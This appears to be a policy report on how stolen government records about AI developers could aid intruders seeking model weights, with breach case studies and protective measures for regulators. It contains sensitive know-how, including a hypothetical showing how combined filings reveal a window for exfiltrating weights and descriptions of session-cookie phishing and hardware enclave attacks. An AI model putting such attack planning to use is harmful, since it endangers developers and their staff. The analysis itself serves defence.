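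Officials may have better evidence that they have not published. In late November, a New York Times reporter wrote that early clues in the CIA case pointed to China but that the investigation was in its "very early stages", according to Defence24's *CIA and ODNI intelligence systems hacked* (2026). By 4 December, the officials who spoke to the Times suspected hackers tied to China. They and outside specialists thought it unusual to see so many intrusions at once, but it was unclear whether the intrusions differed from the opportunistic probing of earlier years, according to Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*.

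WPXI reported that two sources had told CNN in November that the CIA and FBI breaches did not appear to be related. Their account is compatible with the use of ARTEX in both breaches, because unconnected attackers can use the same free program. It fits less well with a single Chinese campaign, though investigators may have learned more in the following days.

As of early December 2026, the US government had not formally attributed any of the four intrusions, and the FBI's alert did not connect ARTEX to them. China denied involvement. No agency had confirmed that the intruders copied sensitive data, and none of the public accounts mentions records on AI companies.

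### The European Commission

The Commission's AI Office is likely to hold some of the most useful records on AI companies, so the Commission's own security matters. The Commission has confirmed at least two breaches since 2025. On 30 January 2026, it found signs of an attack on the system that manages its staff's mobile devices. The intruders may have obtained some employees' names and phone numbers. The Commission said it had contained the attack and cleaned the system within nine hours.

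In March 2026, intruders got into a cloud account that hosted the European Commission's public websites and copied data from it. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, traced the entry to a tampered version of Trivy, a free tool that programmers use to check software for security flaws. The Commission said the attack had not reached its internal systems.

Neither breach is known to have affected the AI Office's files, but both show that attackers can get into systems at the edge of the Commission's network. The AI Office's documents are presumably on internal systems, and there is little public evidence about how well the Commission protects those.

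### Causes the breaches share

**Suppliers** are the most common factor in these breaches. The thief who took the background-check records used a contractor's password, the Treasury's computers were accessed with a BeyondTrust key, the FBI blamed a contractor for the loss of its employees' data, and the Commission's programmers relied on a tool that had been tampered with. An attack through one supplier can also expose many customers at once. The FBI described an ARTEX attack on users of a cloud backup service that gave the intruders access to more than 2,250 customers further down the chain. A government body that collects records on AI companies would probably rely on a cloud provider, a firm that built its reporting portal and perhaps outside technical experts, and intruders could get in through any of them.

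**Stolen credentials** are hard to defend against because an intruder with a valid password looks like a member of staff. They also make encryption less effective. A Homeland Security official told Congress in 2015 that encrypting the background checks would not have stopped the thief, because the system would have decrypted the files for anyone logged in as an authorised user. Encryption probably did protect the chemical plans, because the intruder in that case controlled a device but did not have the keys. The House investigators criticised the personnel agency for being slow to require a second proof of identity, such as a smart card, which would have made KeyPoint's password much less useful.

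**Unpatched software**, particularly on edge devices, can let an attacker in without a password. The chemical-security breach began 13 days after Ivanti disclosed the flaws in its software, when customers had only a temporary workaround. Ivanti released its first patches later, on 31 January. The November 2026 intruders repeatedly tried to exploit known, unpatched weaknesses in their targets' systems, according to Republic World. AI makes this easier by letting attackers try many such weaknesses at many agencies at once.

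**Old systems** are often hard to repair or to fit with newer protections. The head of the personnel agency told Congress that some of its networks were too old to support encryption. The FBI said ARTEX is particularly good at finding neglected systems such as partner portals and legacy services. An office that starts collecting AI records in 2027 can buy new equipment, but may have to connect it to an old network for email and staff logins.

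**Keeping data too long** increases the damage from a breach. The personnel agency said anyone who had gone through one of its background checks since 2000 was probably affected, so a single breach exposed about 15 years of records. CISA kept security plans it no longer had legal power to enforce. EDGAR had a related problem because it accepted real financial results in tests of the file format, which needed only dummy figures.

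**Staff cuts** are a plausible cause of future breaches, but there is little evidence that they caused these. CISA lost more than a third of its workforce in 2025, according to an Axios report relayed by Newsmax's *Foreign Spies Deploying AI in Cyberattacks* (2025). A smaller CISA may be slower to warn other agencies and help them recover. But all five breaches in the table began before the cuts, and no investigator has publicly said that a staff shortage let in the intruders of November 2026. After those intrusions, Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, called for rebuilding the agency, arguing that job cuts had weakened it. Gulf News reported that CISA had also gone nearly two years without a Senate-confirmed leader.

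### How often intruders breach well-protected systems

All of these cases involved unclassified systems, most of which had known faults, so we can't use them to estimate how often intruders get into a well-protected system. For that, we would need to know how many comparable systems governments run, how many of those have faced a serious break-in attempt, and how many thefts no one has noticed. The White House budget office counted 11 major incidents at federal agencies in the 2023 financial year, but did not say how many systems held records as sensitive as the chemical plans, or how well agencies protected the ones that stayed safe. Any figure for the chance of a theft, including the invented 50 per cent used earlier, is therefore a guess.

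Classified systems should be safer because agencies generally do not connect them to the internet, as WPXI noted. An agency could in principle keep its AI records on a classified system, but state offices such as New York's DIGIT receive reports through ordinary web portals, and companies would find it awkward to file on a classified network.

Networks isolated from the internet can also be breached. In 2008, malicious software got into the US military's classified networks from a USB drive plugged into a laptop in the Middle East. William Lynn, then the deputy defence secretary, disclosed this two years later and blamed a foreign intelligence agency.

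In 2016, Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, copied a large part of the agency's hacking tools from a network that was not connected to the internet. He gave them to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them in March 2017. The CIA learned of the theft from that publication, about a year after it happened. An internal task force concluded that if he had given the tools to a foreign state and no one had published them, the agency might still not have known they were missing.

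## How stolen government records could help an intruder enter an AI company

Stolen government files on AI companies would mostly help an intruder prepare, by showing which company to attack, which employee to deceive or where the defences might be weak. Security specialists call this preparation reconnaissance. The intruder must still get into an account or a computer, move from there to the systems they want, and copy out what they find before anyone stops them. The files would help with those later stages only if they contained something very specific, such as a working password or a weakness that the company has not fixed.

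How much the file helps also depends on what the intruder could have learned without it, and on how old it is.

### Choosing the target and the moment

An intruder could use stolen records to decide which developer to attack and when, before contacting anyone at the company. Useful records could include the notices that developers send the European Commission about their largest training runs and California's quarterly risk summaries, which may mention unreleased models.

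Developers save partial copies of the weights during training, but a half-trained model is worth much less than a finished one. An intruder who expects to keep access for only a few days would therefore benefit from knowing when training will finish.

The strongest hacking groups may not need to know when a training run will end, because a group that can stay hidden in an AI company for a year will probably still be there when it does. F5, an American company whose equipment manages and secures network traffic, disclosed in October 2025 that hackers working for a state had broken into its systems. The hackers had been inside for at least 12 months, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026).

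An intruder without the records could estimate the date of a training run from earlier releases, news of a finished data centre or remarks by employees. Espionage groups already time their approaches by the news. In 2025, during US-China trade negotiations, suspected Chinese hackers posed as John Moolenaar, the chair of the House committee on China, and wrote to people involved in the talks, according to Axios' *Chinese cyber spies impersonated key U.S. lawmaker* (2025). A stolen training plan would be more precise than a guess from the news, but it would go out of date within months, or sooner if the company postponed the run.

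Information about where a company keeps its model weights goes out of date more slowly, because moving a large model to another cloud provider takes time and contracts can run for years. The biggest cloud partnerships are public, so a thief could often identify the main provider without the stolen records, but would be less likely to know about a small contractor or research partner that also holds a copy.

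No known intruder has used a stolen government record to time a break-in at an AI company. The thieves who read unpublished company filings in the SEC's EDGAR system used them to time share trades.

### Approaching people

From 2027, New York and Illinois will hold the names and contact details of the people who answer the state's questions about each large developer. A regulator's mailbox may be even more useful to an intruder, because it shows how officials write to the company, what they have asked for and when they expect an answer. The intruder could use this information to persuade someone to open a malicious file or sign in on a fake login page, and so gain a first account inside the company.

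Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes a recent campaign of this type against AI policy experts in the United States. The security company attributed it to TA419, its name for a China-aligned group. From 8 July, the group wrote as Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and later as Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist. In February, it had posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think-tank analyst for feedback on the military use of Claude.

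The opening emails contained nothing malicious. They invited the recipient to join a fictitious "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or contribute to a Senate report on export controls. Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026) reported that anyone who replied received a link to an imitation of Microsoft's file-sharing service. As the victim typed a password and one-time code, the fake page passed them to Microsoft, so the login succeeded. The group was trying to capture the session cookie, a small file that a website uses to recognize a browser that has already signed in. Whoever holds the cookie can open the account without the password or another code.

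The group wrote to fewer than ten people, according to Reuters' *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*. One of them, former White House official Alex Engler, told Reuters that the message from "Parker" had "felt slightly, nebulously off", and he learned it was fake by asking others in the field. Published reports on the campaign do not describe the group getting into anyone's account.

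The campaign shows that this group is willing to study the AI policy world and impersonate an official, but not that it tried to enter an AI company. Proofpoint thought the choice of targets suggested an interest in American policymaking, not only in stealing technology. The group also seems to have impersonated Parker without using stolen records, because his name and former job are public.

Engler might have been less likely to doubt the email if its sender had drawn on stolen correspondence. A stranger's email about a new committee looks suspicious, but a company lawyer who has just sent a state office a risk summary expects questions about it. A thief who had read the summary could quote from it and mention the real deadline for a reply. The thief would still need the lawyer to trust a false address or link, unless the email came from the official's mailbox.

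In November 2025, OpenAI warned customers about the theft of much less detailed personal data. An attacker had broken into Mixpanel, a company that measured how people used OpenAI's website for software developers, and copied customers' names, email addresses, approximate locations and account numbers. OpenAI said in *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) that the attacker had obtained no passwords, payment details or conversations with its models. But it warned customers that someone could use the data for phishing, and reminded them that it never asks for passwords or codes by email.

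OpenAI's warning is good evidence that a frontier AI company thinks names and account details can help a phisher, but not that anyone used them, since OpenAI had found no effect on systems or data outside Mixpanel. The data described OpenAI's customers, so it would have been little help in choosing which OpenAI employee to deceive.

Attackers can impersonate AI companies and pick out individual targets without any of this information. Over three days in April 2026, someone sent emails that seemed to come from Anthropic to more than 2,000 organisations, claiming that the recipient's account had broken the rules, according to Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026). In May 2024, SweetSpecter, the group that phished OpenAI's staff, wrote to fewer than ten people tied to one leading American AI organisation, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) and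 ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials*.

A list of contacts would probably save a capable group a few days of research, and it would stay useful until the people on it changed jobs. A current email exchange would be more useful, but messages that build on it may be convincing for only a few weeks, because a question about an old report would look odd.

### Knowing the defences

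An intruder who has chosen a target company would want its answers to the European AI Office about its security practices. If those answers show which systems can reach the model weights or which protections are unfinished, the intruder can spend less time searching for a way in. If they show where the company monitors its systems, the intruder can avoid those places once inside. Breach reports and unredacted audit findings could help in the same way.

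An outsider can learn part of how a company defends itself by testing the systems it exposes to the internet, or by reading job advertisements that name its security products. Testing the inner network is harder and might alert the company, but reading a stolen description of that network would not.

The F5 breach is the best recent precedent for the theft of such information. According to F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the American stock-market regulator, the intruders reached the system where the company develops BIG-IP, its main line of products. They took part of the source code, information about undisclosed weaknesses that F5 was still working on, and details of how a small percentage of customers had set up their equipment. F5 blamed an unnamed state. People familiar with the matter, cited in Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Hackers Blamed for Severe Breach at US Cyber Firm F5*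 (2025), said the hackers were Chinese.

F5 learned of the intrusion on 9 August 2025 and disclosed it publicly on 15 October, after the Justice Department had approved a delay. It released patches for the flaws at the same time. The thieves therefore probably had descriptions of some flaws for at least 67 days before customers could patch them.

CISA called the thieves an imminent threat to federal networks that used F5's products. According to FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025), CISA said they could study the stolen code for further flaws and develop attacks on particular systems. FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for the US government, gave the providers a week to install the fixes or protect their equipment another way.

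A week after the disclosure, F5's security chief wrote in *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) that the company had seen no one exploiting the flaws in the stolen files. He said the October repairs covered the high-severity ones.

In March 2026, F5 discovered that attackers were exploiting a flaw it had repaired in October. F5 had thought the flaw could only make its equipment stop working. When it learned that attackers could also use the flaw to run their own programs on the equipment, it raised the flaw's severity score from 7.5 to 9.8 out of 10. (The earlier score comes from NCSC New Zealand's *CVE-2025-53521 affecting F5 Big-IP Access Policy Manager* (2026).) Customers who had installed the October repair promptly may have escaped the attacks.

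No public account says that this flaw was in the stolen files, or that the thieves were the ones exploiting it. The flaw could plausibly have been in the files, given the timing and the original score, but hackers who had never seen the files could also have found it by studying the published fix.

The case does show that information about a weakness can stay useful for at least five months after a fix is released, because some customers are slow to install it. The information can even become more useful if the weakness turns out to be worse than its discoverer thought. Officials therefore can't be sure that an entry marked "minor" in an old security report would be useless to a thief.

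The weaknesses described in a government file on an AI company are usually in the company's own systems, so it can start repairing them on the day it learns of the theft. A weakness in F5's products, by contrast, remains open until thousands of customers repair their own equipment. But the AI company needs the government to tell it quickly, and CISA took about five months to notify chemical companies that an intruder might have seen their security plans.

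A description of a network's basic layout, like the manuals stolen from the Office of Personnel Management, would stay accurate much longer than a list of its flaws.

### Locating sites and suppliers

An intruder can use export licences and data centre registers to find out which buildings and companies a developer depends on. These records would be most useful to an intruder who had found no direct way in and was looking for an indirect one.

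The addresses add little, since most are easy to find. It is harder to find out which developer uses a particular building, especially if the developer rents space under another company's name. Because buildings don't move, this information can remain useful for years.

Suppliers' names are more useful, though some are more useful than others. Anyone with some technical skill could probably have discovered that OpenAI used Mixpanel, because web analytics software usually runs in the visitor's browser. But an outsider would rarely see any trace of the firm that maintains a data centre's cooling system or stores a developer's backups. An intruder who found those firms named in a government record might save months of searching.

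The files stolen from F5 show what a supplier can know about its customers. A week after F5 disclosed the theft, most of the customer information it had found in the files was internal notes about its dealings with customers. Such notes can cover faults that customers reported and repairs they requested. A thief who knew that an AI company used a certain supplier would have a reason to steal such notes from that supplier.

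In 2026, attackers reached OpenAI through a software supplier by tampering with packages from TanStack, a free set of tools for building websites. The incident affected the signing keys for OpenAI's apps on Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. Computers use signatures made with such keys to check that an app comes from its developer. OpenAI said in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* that it had found no malicious software signed as its own and was replacing the certificates. The attack shows that intruders can reach an AI company through its suppliers, but these attackers didn't need a secret list of OpenAI's suppliers. TanStack is free and popular, so they could expect to reach many companies at once.

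A list of suppliers can go out of date quickly. OpenAI, for example, stopped using Mixpanel within 17 days of Mixpanel discovering its breach. A contractor that runs part of a data centre is much harder to replace, so its name might stay useful to an intruder for as long as the data centre operates.

### Misusing trusted connections

Some government records could give an intruder access without further deception. They include login details for an evaluator's test account, a state's reporting portal or the Energy Department's Genesis Mission systems. Anyone who stole these would start with a connection the company already trusts.

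A stolen evaluator's account would not usually give an intruder access to the model's weights. An intruder could use a reporting portal to get into the company only if an employee downloaded something from it, such as a form in which the intruder had hidden malware.

The clearest precedent for this use of stolen correspondence began in late November 2023, when the Russian group Midnight Blizzard guessed the password of an old test account at Microsoft. Microsoft (2024) said the group used the account to read the email of a small number of employees, including senior leaders and members of the security and legal teams. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024.

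In March, Microsoft reported that the group was using information from the stolen emails to get into more of Microsoft's systems and had reached some of its source code. The emails also contained "secrets" that customers had shared with Microsoft, which can include passwords and the keys that let one program connect to another. In February the group had increased some parts of its attack, such as trying common passwords on many accounts, by as much as tenfold from January. Microsoft thought the group might be using the emails to work out where to attack next.

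Some of the stolen emails were between Microsoft and US government agencies. CISA's *ED 24-02*, an emergency order to those agencies, said the group was using login details from such emails to enter, or try to enter, Microsoft customers' systems. CISA told the agencies to deal with any exposed passwords and keys immediately and to finish resetting related ones by 30 April, 109 days after Microsoft detected the intrusion.

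This is fairly strong evidence that a state will search stolen correspondence for ways into other systems, and that it sometimes works. The success Microsoft confirmed was against its own systems, after the group had stolen its emails. Neither Microsoft nor CISA said how many of the attempts against customers succeeded, and as of March, Microsoft had found no sign that the group had compromised Microsoft-hosted customer-facing systems.

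The parallel with AI regulation is closest where officials and companies email each other login details. If a developer emailed an evaluator a password for an unreleased model, an intruder reading the evaluator's mailbox could use it until someone changed it. The intruder would have almost no other way to learn that password. But the company could set the password to expire within hours, and a one-time code would expire in about a minute.

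### A hypothetical stolen report

Suppose that a fictional AI developer, Company A, files a quarterly report with a regulator on 15 January, and that a foreign intelligence service copies it a week later. The report contains three items:

- **A contact:** the name, email address and telephone number of the company's head of regulatory affairs.
- **A training date:** a large run will start on 1 March and finish around 10 June.
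- **Planned security upgrades:** all staff will sign in with passkeys by 31 May, and the company will limit bulk copying from the storage that holds its weights by 31 July.

No American state currently requires a report with all three. Such a report is closer to what the Commerce Department might have received under its 2024 proposal.

An intelligence service that has stolen a company's report can pose as the regulator and send the contact named in it a believable question about her own filing. The service might have found her name on a professional networking site, so the name alone saves it only a little work. She could still expose the deception by phoning the regulator on a number she already had. Proofpoint gave similar advice to TA419's targets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy*. Even if she were deceived, her account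 should have no access to the model weights, and the intruder would have to find another route from her computer to an engineer's.

The training date shows that the weights will be ready in June, so any access the service gains in the spring has to last until then. The date does not help the service get in. Company A could make it harder to keep access by signing everyone out shortly before the run ends and requiring them to sign in again. An intruder who relied on a stolen session cookie would lose access, though one who had installed a hidden program might keep it.

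The list of upgrades is the most revealing item because it shows what the company lacks today. Until 31 May, some employees will still sign in with one-time codes, which a fake login page can pass on, as TA419's did. A passkey would not work on a fake page because it responds only to the real website. The new limit on copying large files does not take effect until 31 July, so before then it won't stop someone who reaches the right storage. The company could still prevent the theft in the meantime by requiring a second employee to approve any export of the weights.

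An intruder who combined the three items could learn that if he got in before 31 May and stayed hidden, he would have about seven weeks, from 10 June to 31 July, when the weights existed but the copying limit did not. He could not learn this from any single item. By August, if Company A had kept to its schedule, little in the report would still be useful to him except the contact's name.

Some invented figures illustrate how the report and the ordinary controls affect the risk. Without the report, an attempt would have a 10 per cent chance of deceiving an employee, then a 20 per cent chance of getting past the sign-in, then a 5 per cent chance of reaching and copying the weights. The overall chance of success would be 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05, or 0.1 per cent. If the report raised the chance of deceiving an employee to 30 per cent and the chance of reaching and copying the weights to 10 per cent,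 the overall chance would be 0.6 per cent, six times as high.

Suppose that Company A introduced passkeys early and cut the middle figure from 20 per cent to 1 per cent. Even with the stolen report, an intruder's chance of success would fall to 0.30 × 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.03 per cent, which is lower than before the theft. This calculation treats the three steps as independent and counts only one attempt, whereas a patient intelligence service would make many and look for ways to bypass the sign-in. Still, a record that helps at two steps can multiply the risk quickly, and one good control at the third can more than cancel the increase.

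### The missing precedent

No one in these cases used records stolen from a government to get into an AI company. Midnight Blizzard used emails stolen from Microsoft to enter other systems. The F5 thieves took descriptions of weaknesses in F5's products from F5 itself. The Mixpanel data concerned an AI company's customers and has no known later use, and TA419 appears to have relied on public information. The breaches of government systems, such as the one that exposed chemical plants' security plans, have not led to any publicly known break-in at an AI company.

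This absence is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the state laws and the European Commission's enforcement powers are new. In 2024, regulators had much less information about AI companies for an intelligence service to steal.

Capable groups may also have little need for the files. SweetSpecter found OpenAI employees to write to, and TA419 found a believable official to imitate, but neither is known to have used stolen records. The Microsoft case supports a narrower concern, that officials and companies might leave passwords and other secrets in their emails. The argument that stealing training dates and contact lists would lead to a break-in still rests mostly on judgement.

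Even if a case had occurred, the company might not recognise it, since a phishing email rarely shows where the sender found the recipient's name. A company could check for this by giving each regulator a different contact address used nowhere else. A phishing email to that address would be good evidence that someone had read the filing, though they might have stolen the company's copy rather than the regulator's.

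## Ways to protect the records governments hold

The easiest way for a government to protect companies' information is usually to ask for less of it, since it can't lose records it never collected. Officials often need much less detail than a company could give them. When they need the full details, they can read them at the company, or take a copy and guard it.

### Collecting less

An attestation is a signed statement that something is true. A regulator could ask a company whether everyone with access to the model weights uses a passkey, and have a senior executive sign the answer, instead of asking the company to describe how its employees sign in. Someone who stole a record of a "yes" answer would learn very little.

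A "no" would be more dangerous than a "yes", because a spy could use it to identify the weakest company almost as well as with a full description. The regulator could hear such answers in person, keep them on paper in a safe, and record on its computers only that the company had replied. But officials can't tell a careful "yes" from a careless one, so attestations wouldn't mean much without penalties for false answers and an occasional inspection.

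Ranges work in a similar way for numbers and dates. A company might report that a training run will finish in the second quarter instead of on 10 June. An intruder who wants the finished weights would have to stay hidden for up to 13 weeks to be sure of being present when the run ends. But a range also hides changes from the regulator. If a company has to report only that its computing cluster is one to three times the reporting threshold, it could more than double the cluster without changing its answer.

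Some proposals call for far more disclosure. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers tell governments about known vulnerabilities in the software and hardware they use, why they use those products anyway, and where the data centres they train in are located. There is a good reason to collect this information, because an official who saw the same flawed component at four companies could warn all of them, but a document containing it would also be nearly ideal for an intruder. Governments could more safely ask how many serious flaws a company has left unrepaired for more than 30 days, though officials would then not learn which flawed components companies share.

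Deleting records early limits how much an intruder can steal in a single breach. A regulator could delete a training date once the run is over, and a description of a weakness once the company has fixed it. It would have to delete the backups too. But if a model causes an accident in 2029, investigators may need the deleted records to learn what the company told officials in 2027. Deletion also doesn't prevent an intruder who stays in the system from copying each new report as it arrives.

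### Leaving the information with the company

Chemical-weapons inspectors have worked under rules of this kind for decades. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants to check that countries are keeping to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The plants have trade secrets to protect, and some inspections cover military sites.

Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, inspectors may request only the information they need for their task, and may not record unrelated things they happen to see. Photographs, plans and other papers needed only to inspect one plant can stay locked up there. The inspection report may contain only facts relevant to compliance. As far as possible, the OPCW must store its records in a form that doesn't directly identify the plant.

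The annex also covers staff. Each job description states which confidential information the employee may see, and each employee signs a secrecy agreement that lasts until five years after they leave. A country gets at least 30 days' notice before the OPCW clears an employee to see confidential information about it. According to a guide by NACWC, India's authority for the convention, the hosts of an inspection may also watch everything the inspectors do and ask for copies of the data they gather. A plant can therefore know exactly what information the inspectors took, which would help it a great deal after a breach.

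An AI regulator could borrow most of this. Its inspectors could read a company's security plan in a reading room, on a computer with no network connection, and leave with a one-page finding. Illinois has adopted a version of this idea by letting companies forbid its auditors from copying documents or taking notes.

Removing names from the records would help less than it does for chemical plants, because there are thousands of plants but Commerce expected at most 15 AI companies to report in 2024. A thief could probably recognise several of these companies from the size of their clusters. Kolt and colleagues also noted that the tests in a report can reveal which developer it describes.

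On-site inspection takes up the regulator's staff time, though perhaps not much. If three inspectors spent a week at each of 15 companies twice a year, the visits would take 90 working weeks, or about two full-time jobs, plus preparation and travel. Finding inspectors who understand the systems would be harder. Inspectors would also have to return to a company to check a detail, and couldn't compare two companies' plans side by side.

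Someone could still steal the plan from the company, but that risk exists anyway. The new weakness is the inspectors. A foreign service could recruit an inspector, who remembers what she read, or break into the laptop on which she writes her finding.

Regulators can also run tests on the developer's own systems, as the American and British testing institutes already do through interfaces that companies control. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, Daily Sabah reported. This would keep more of the results at the company, but it would make the evaluators' accounts much more valuable to steal, because a thief could use them to enter those systems. Requiring evaluators to work on company machines at the company's premises would remove the remote login. However, the company could then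 see which questions they ask, and a company that wanted a good result might prepare its next model for those questions.

### The attempt to hack the OPCW

The OPCW's rules did not stop Russian military intelligence from trying to break into it. In April 2018, four Russian officers parked a hired car at the hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters, with equipment in the boot for breaking into its Wi-Fi network and an antenna under a jacket on the rear shelf. Dutch intelligence officers intervened on 13 April while the equipment was running and escorted the men out of the country, according to ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018), a reprint of the Dutch government's announcement.

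The officers came in person because an easier method had reportedly failed. IDSA (2018), an Indian defence research institute, cited reports that spear-phishing emails to the headquarters had not worked. A news article archived by News Sniffer reported that the antenna was meant to capture staff logins. It also mentioned train tickets to Basel and online searches for the Spiez laboratory, a Swiss centre for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, so a second target seems likely.

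No one has shown that the officers wanted records about chemical plants. The OPCW was then investigating the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England, which would have been a more obvious reason for Russia's interest. Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'* reports that Dutch officials said they didn't know whether the operation was connected to the Skripal case.

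The attempt on the OPCW shows that good defences against phishing may lead a determined intelligence service to try more expensive methods, including sending people. The host country's counter-intelligence service stopped the attempt, having followed the men around The Hague with help from Britain. The EU AI Office could hope for similar help from Belgium, and a state office in New York from the FBI, but neither could count on such an operation being detected in time.

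One of the four officers had earlier worked in Malaysia, targeting the investigation into the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. On-site inspection would also give such a team more places where it could park close to a target. An inspector in a hotel near a data centre would be easier to reach than a government headquarters, so inspectors should carry as little data as possible.

### Receiving and storing the records

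The web portals that commenters suggested to Commerce would be safer than email. In the best version, each company would encrypt its report so that only the regulator's private key could unlock it, and the regulator would keep that key on a computer that never connects to the internet. An intruder who took over the portal would find only encrypted files. CISA's chemical-security files probably stayed safe in the 2024 intrusion for much the same reason.

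This arrangement would be less convenient for officials, who would have to carry each file to the offline computer by hand and could search the reports only there. It would not stop an official from stealing the reports, or an intruder from copying a draft at the company before anyone encrypted it.

A portal can also make impersonation harder. If a regulator promised to ask questions only through the portal, company staff could treat any question emailed in its name as fraudulent. An intruder would then have to get into the portal to pose as an official.

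A classified network is harder for outsiders to reach, but everyone who uses it needs a security clearance, and it would not stop an insider like the CIA's Joshua Schulte.

Logs of who opened which file are the main defence against insiders and stolen passwords. The standard alarm goes off when someone downloads an unusually large number of files, but it would be of little use here because a thief who wants the records of 15 companies needs only 15 files. A better system would notify officials each time their accounts were used to open a report, and require a second official to approve any copying. Both measures would slow down honest work, and a thief could still photograph the screen.

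Companies that learn of a breach promptly can make any stolen information go out of date sooner. An AI company warned within 72 hours, instead of the five months that CISA took to warn chemical companies, could replace its contacts, bring forward a security upgrade or delay a training run. The regulator would sometimes raise a false alarm, because it would have to warn companies before it knew whether the intruder had taken anything. A company's visible reaction could also alert an intruder whom investigators were still watching.

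### Splitting the records

A regulator could put training dates in one system, security findings in another and contacts in a third, so that no single break-in reveals all of them. Kolt and colleagues suggested sending different information to different agencies, for example cyber risks to a cybersecurity agency and biological risks to a biosecurity agency.

Splitting records across several systems makes it more likely that the government will lose some of them but less likely that it will lose them all. Suppose, for illustration, that each system has a 10 per cent chance of a breach over ten years and that breaches are independent. With one system, the chance of losing everything is 10 per cent. With three, the chance of losing at least one part is 27 per cent (1 − 0.9³), and the chance of losing all three is 0.1 per cent (0.1³).

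The average loss is the same in both cases, since each part still has a 10 per cent chance of being stolen. Splitting the records therefore helps only if they are worth more together than separately. Records on AI companies probably are, as the stolen report on Company A illustrated.

The government must also defend three systems instead of one, and a small office might defend them badly. Breaches are also rarely independent. If all three systems use the same cloud provider or accept the same staff passwords, one break-in can open them all.

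Copying is worse than splitting. If three agencies each held the complete file, the chance of losing everything would be 27 per cent.

### Hash commitments

A regulator that leaves a document with the company needs to know that the company won't rewrite it before the inspector arrives. A hash function offers an easy way to check. It turns any document into a short fingerprint, and nobody can practically work backwards from the fingerprint to the document. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a fingerprint of 64 letters and digits. The fingerprint of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" with 185f8db3, and almost all the remaining characters differ too.

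Suppose a company finishes a 40-page security plan in January, files only the plan's fingerprint, and keeps the plan itself. In June an inspector visits, runs the same calculation on the plan the company shows her, and compares the result with the filed fingerprint. If they match, she is reading the January text, because changing even a comma would have produced a different fingerprint.

A thief can work out a short answer from its fingerprint by trying every possibility. For example, a thief who knew that a fingerprint stood for a date in 2027 could calculate the fingerprints of all 365 dates in less than a second and see which one matched. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the date before calculating the fingerprint, and giving the inspector the number later.

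With a hash commitment, a company files only a document's fingerprint, so the regulator can't read the document until the company produces it. This suits information that officials may need to check later, but not warnings. A matching fingerprint proves that the document is unchanged, but the document could have been false when the company filed the fingerprint. A company could also file fingerprints of two different plans and show the inspector whichever looked better, unless the regulator allows only one for each report. If the company loses the plan, the regulator can't recover it from the fingerprint.

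### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects data while a computer is working on it. A suitable chip keeps the data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a sealed part of the processor. It also produces a signed record of which program is running, so someone elsewhere can check that nobody has swapped the program.

A regulator and a company could agree on a program that reads the company's full test results and reports only whether any exceeded a danger limit. The officials would never hold the results, and the owner of the server couldn't read them. But someone would have to write and check the program, and officials would get answers only to the questions they had planned in advance. If an answer surprised them, they would still have to visit the company.

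An intruder with an official's login could get any answer the official could. If the program allowed unlimited questions, the intruder could ask many narrow ones and piece together the hidden results.

Someone with physical access to a server can break the protection these chips provide. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD machines using less than $1,000 of equipment attached to the server's memory. The risk therefore depends on where the server is kept. A dishonest official could use the attack to read a company's data if the server is in a government building, and an employee could use it to fake a good result if the server is at the company.

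### The NSA's warning about encryption

On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's most sensitive networks, told the networks' operators to "immediately accelerate" a change of encryption methods. In a joint statement with CISA and the White House cyber office, the NSA said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The three bodies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

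They did not say which companies had made the discoveries or which systems were affected. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical method that weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards the US government chose to withstand future quantum computers, but said the method had no practical consequences. A US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The NSA's guidance still recommended both standards.

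The guidance told operators to list the public-key encryption they use and remove several methods the government has not approved. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported that operators should isolate and monitor equipment they can't fix immediately. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for these networks must use quantum-resistant methods. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) stressed the advice to buy systems with replaceable encryption, because equipment bought now may stay in use for years.

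These rules cover military, intelligence and similar systems, so most records on AI companies are outside them. An executive order from earlier in 2026 sets later deadlines for other federal agencies. Otto gave the final deadline as 2030, but Matishak and Martin gave it as 2035, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for parts of the work on the most important systems. California's emergency office and the EU AI Office would have to make the change under their own rules.

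The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can decrypt it. A thief who copies an encrypted file in 2026 can keep it for ten years, and the regulator can't apply stronger encryption to the stolen copy.

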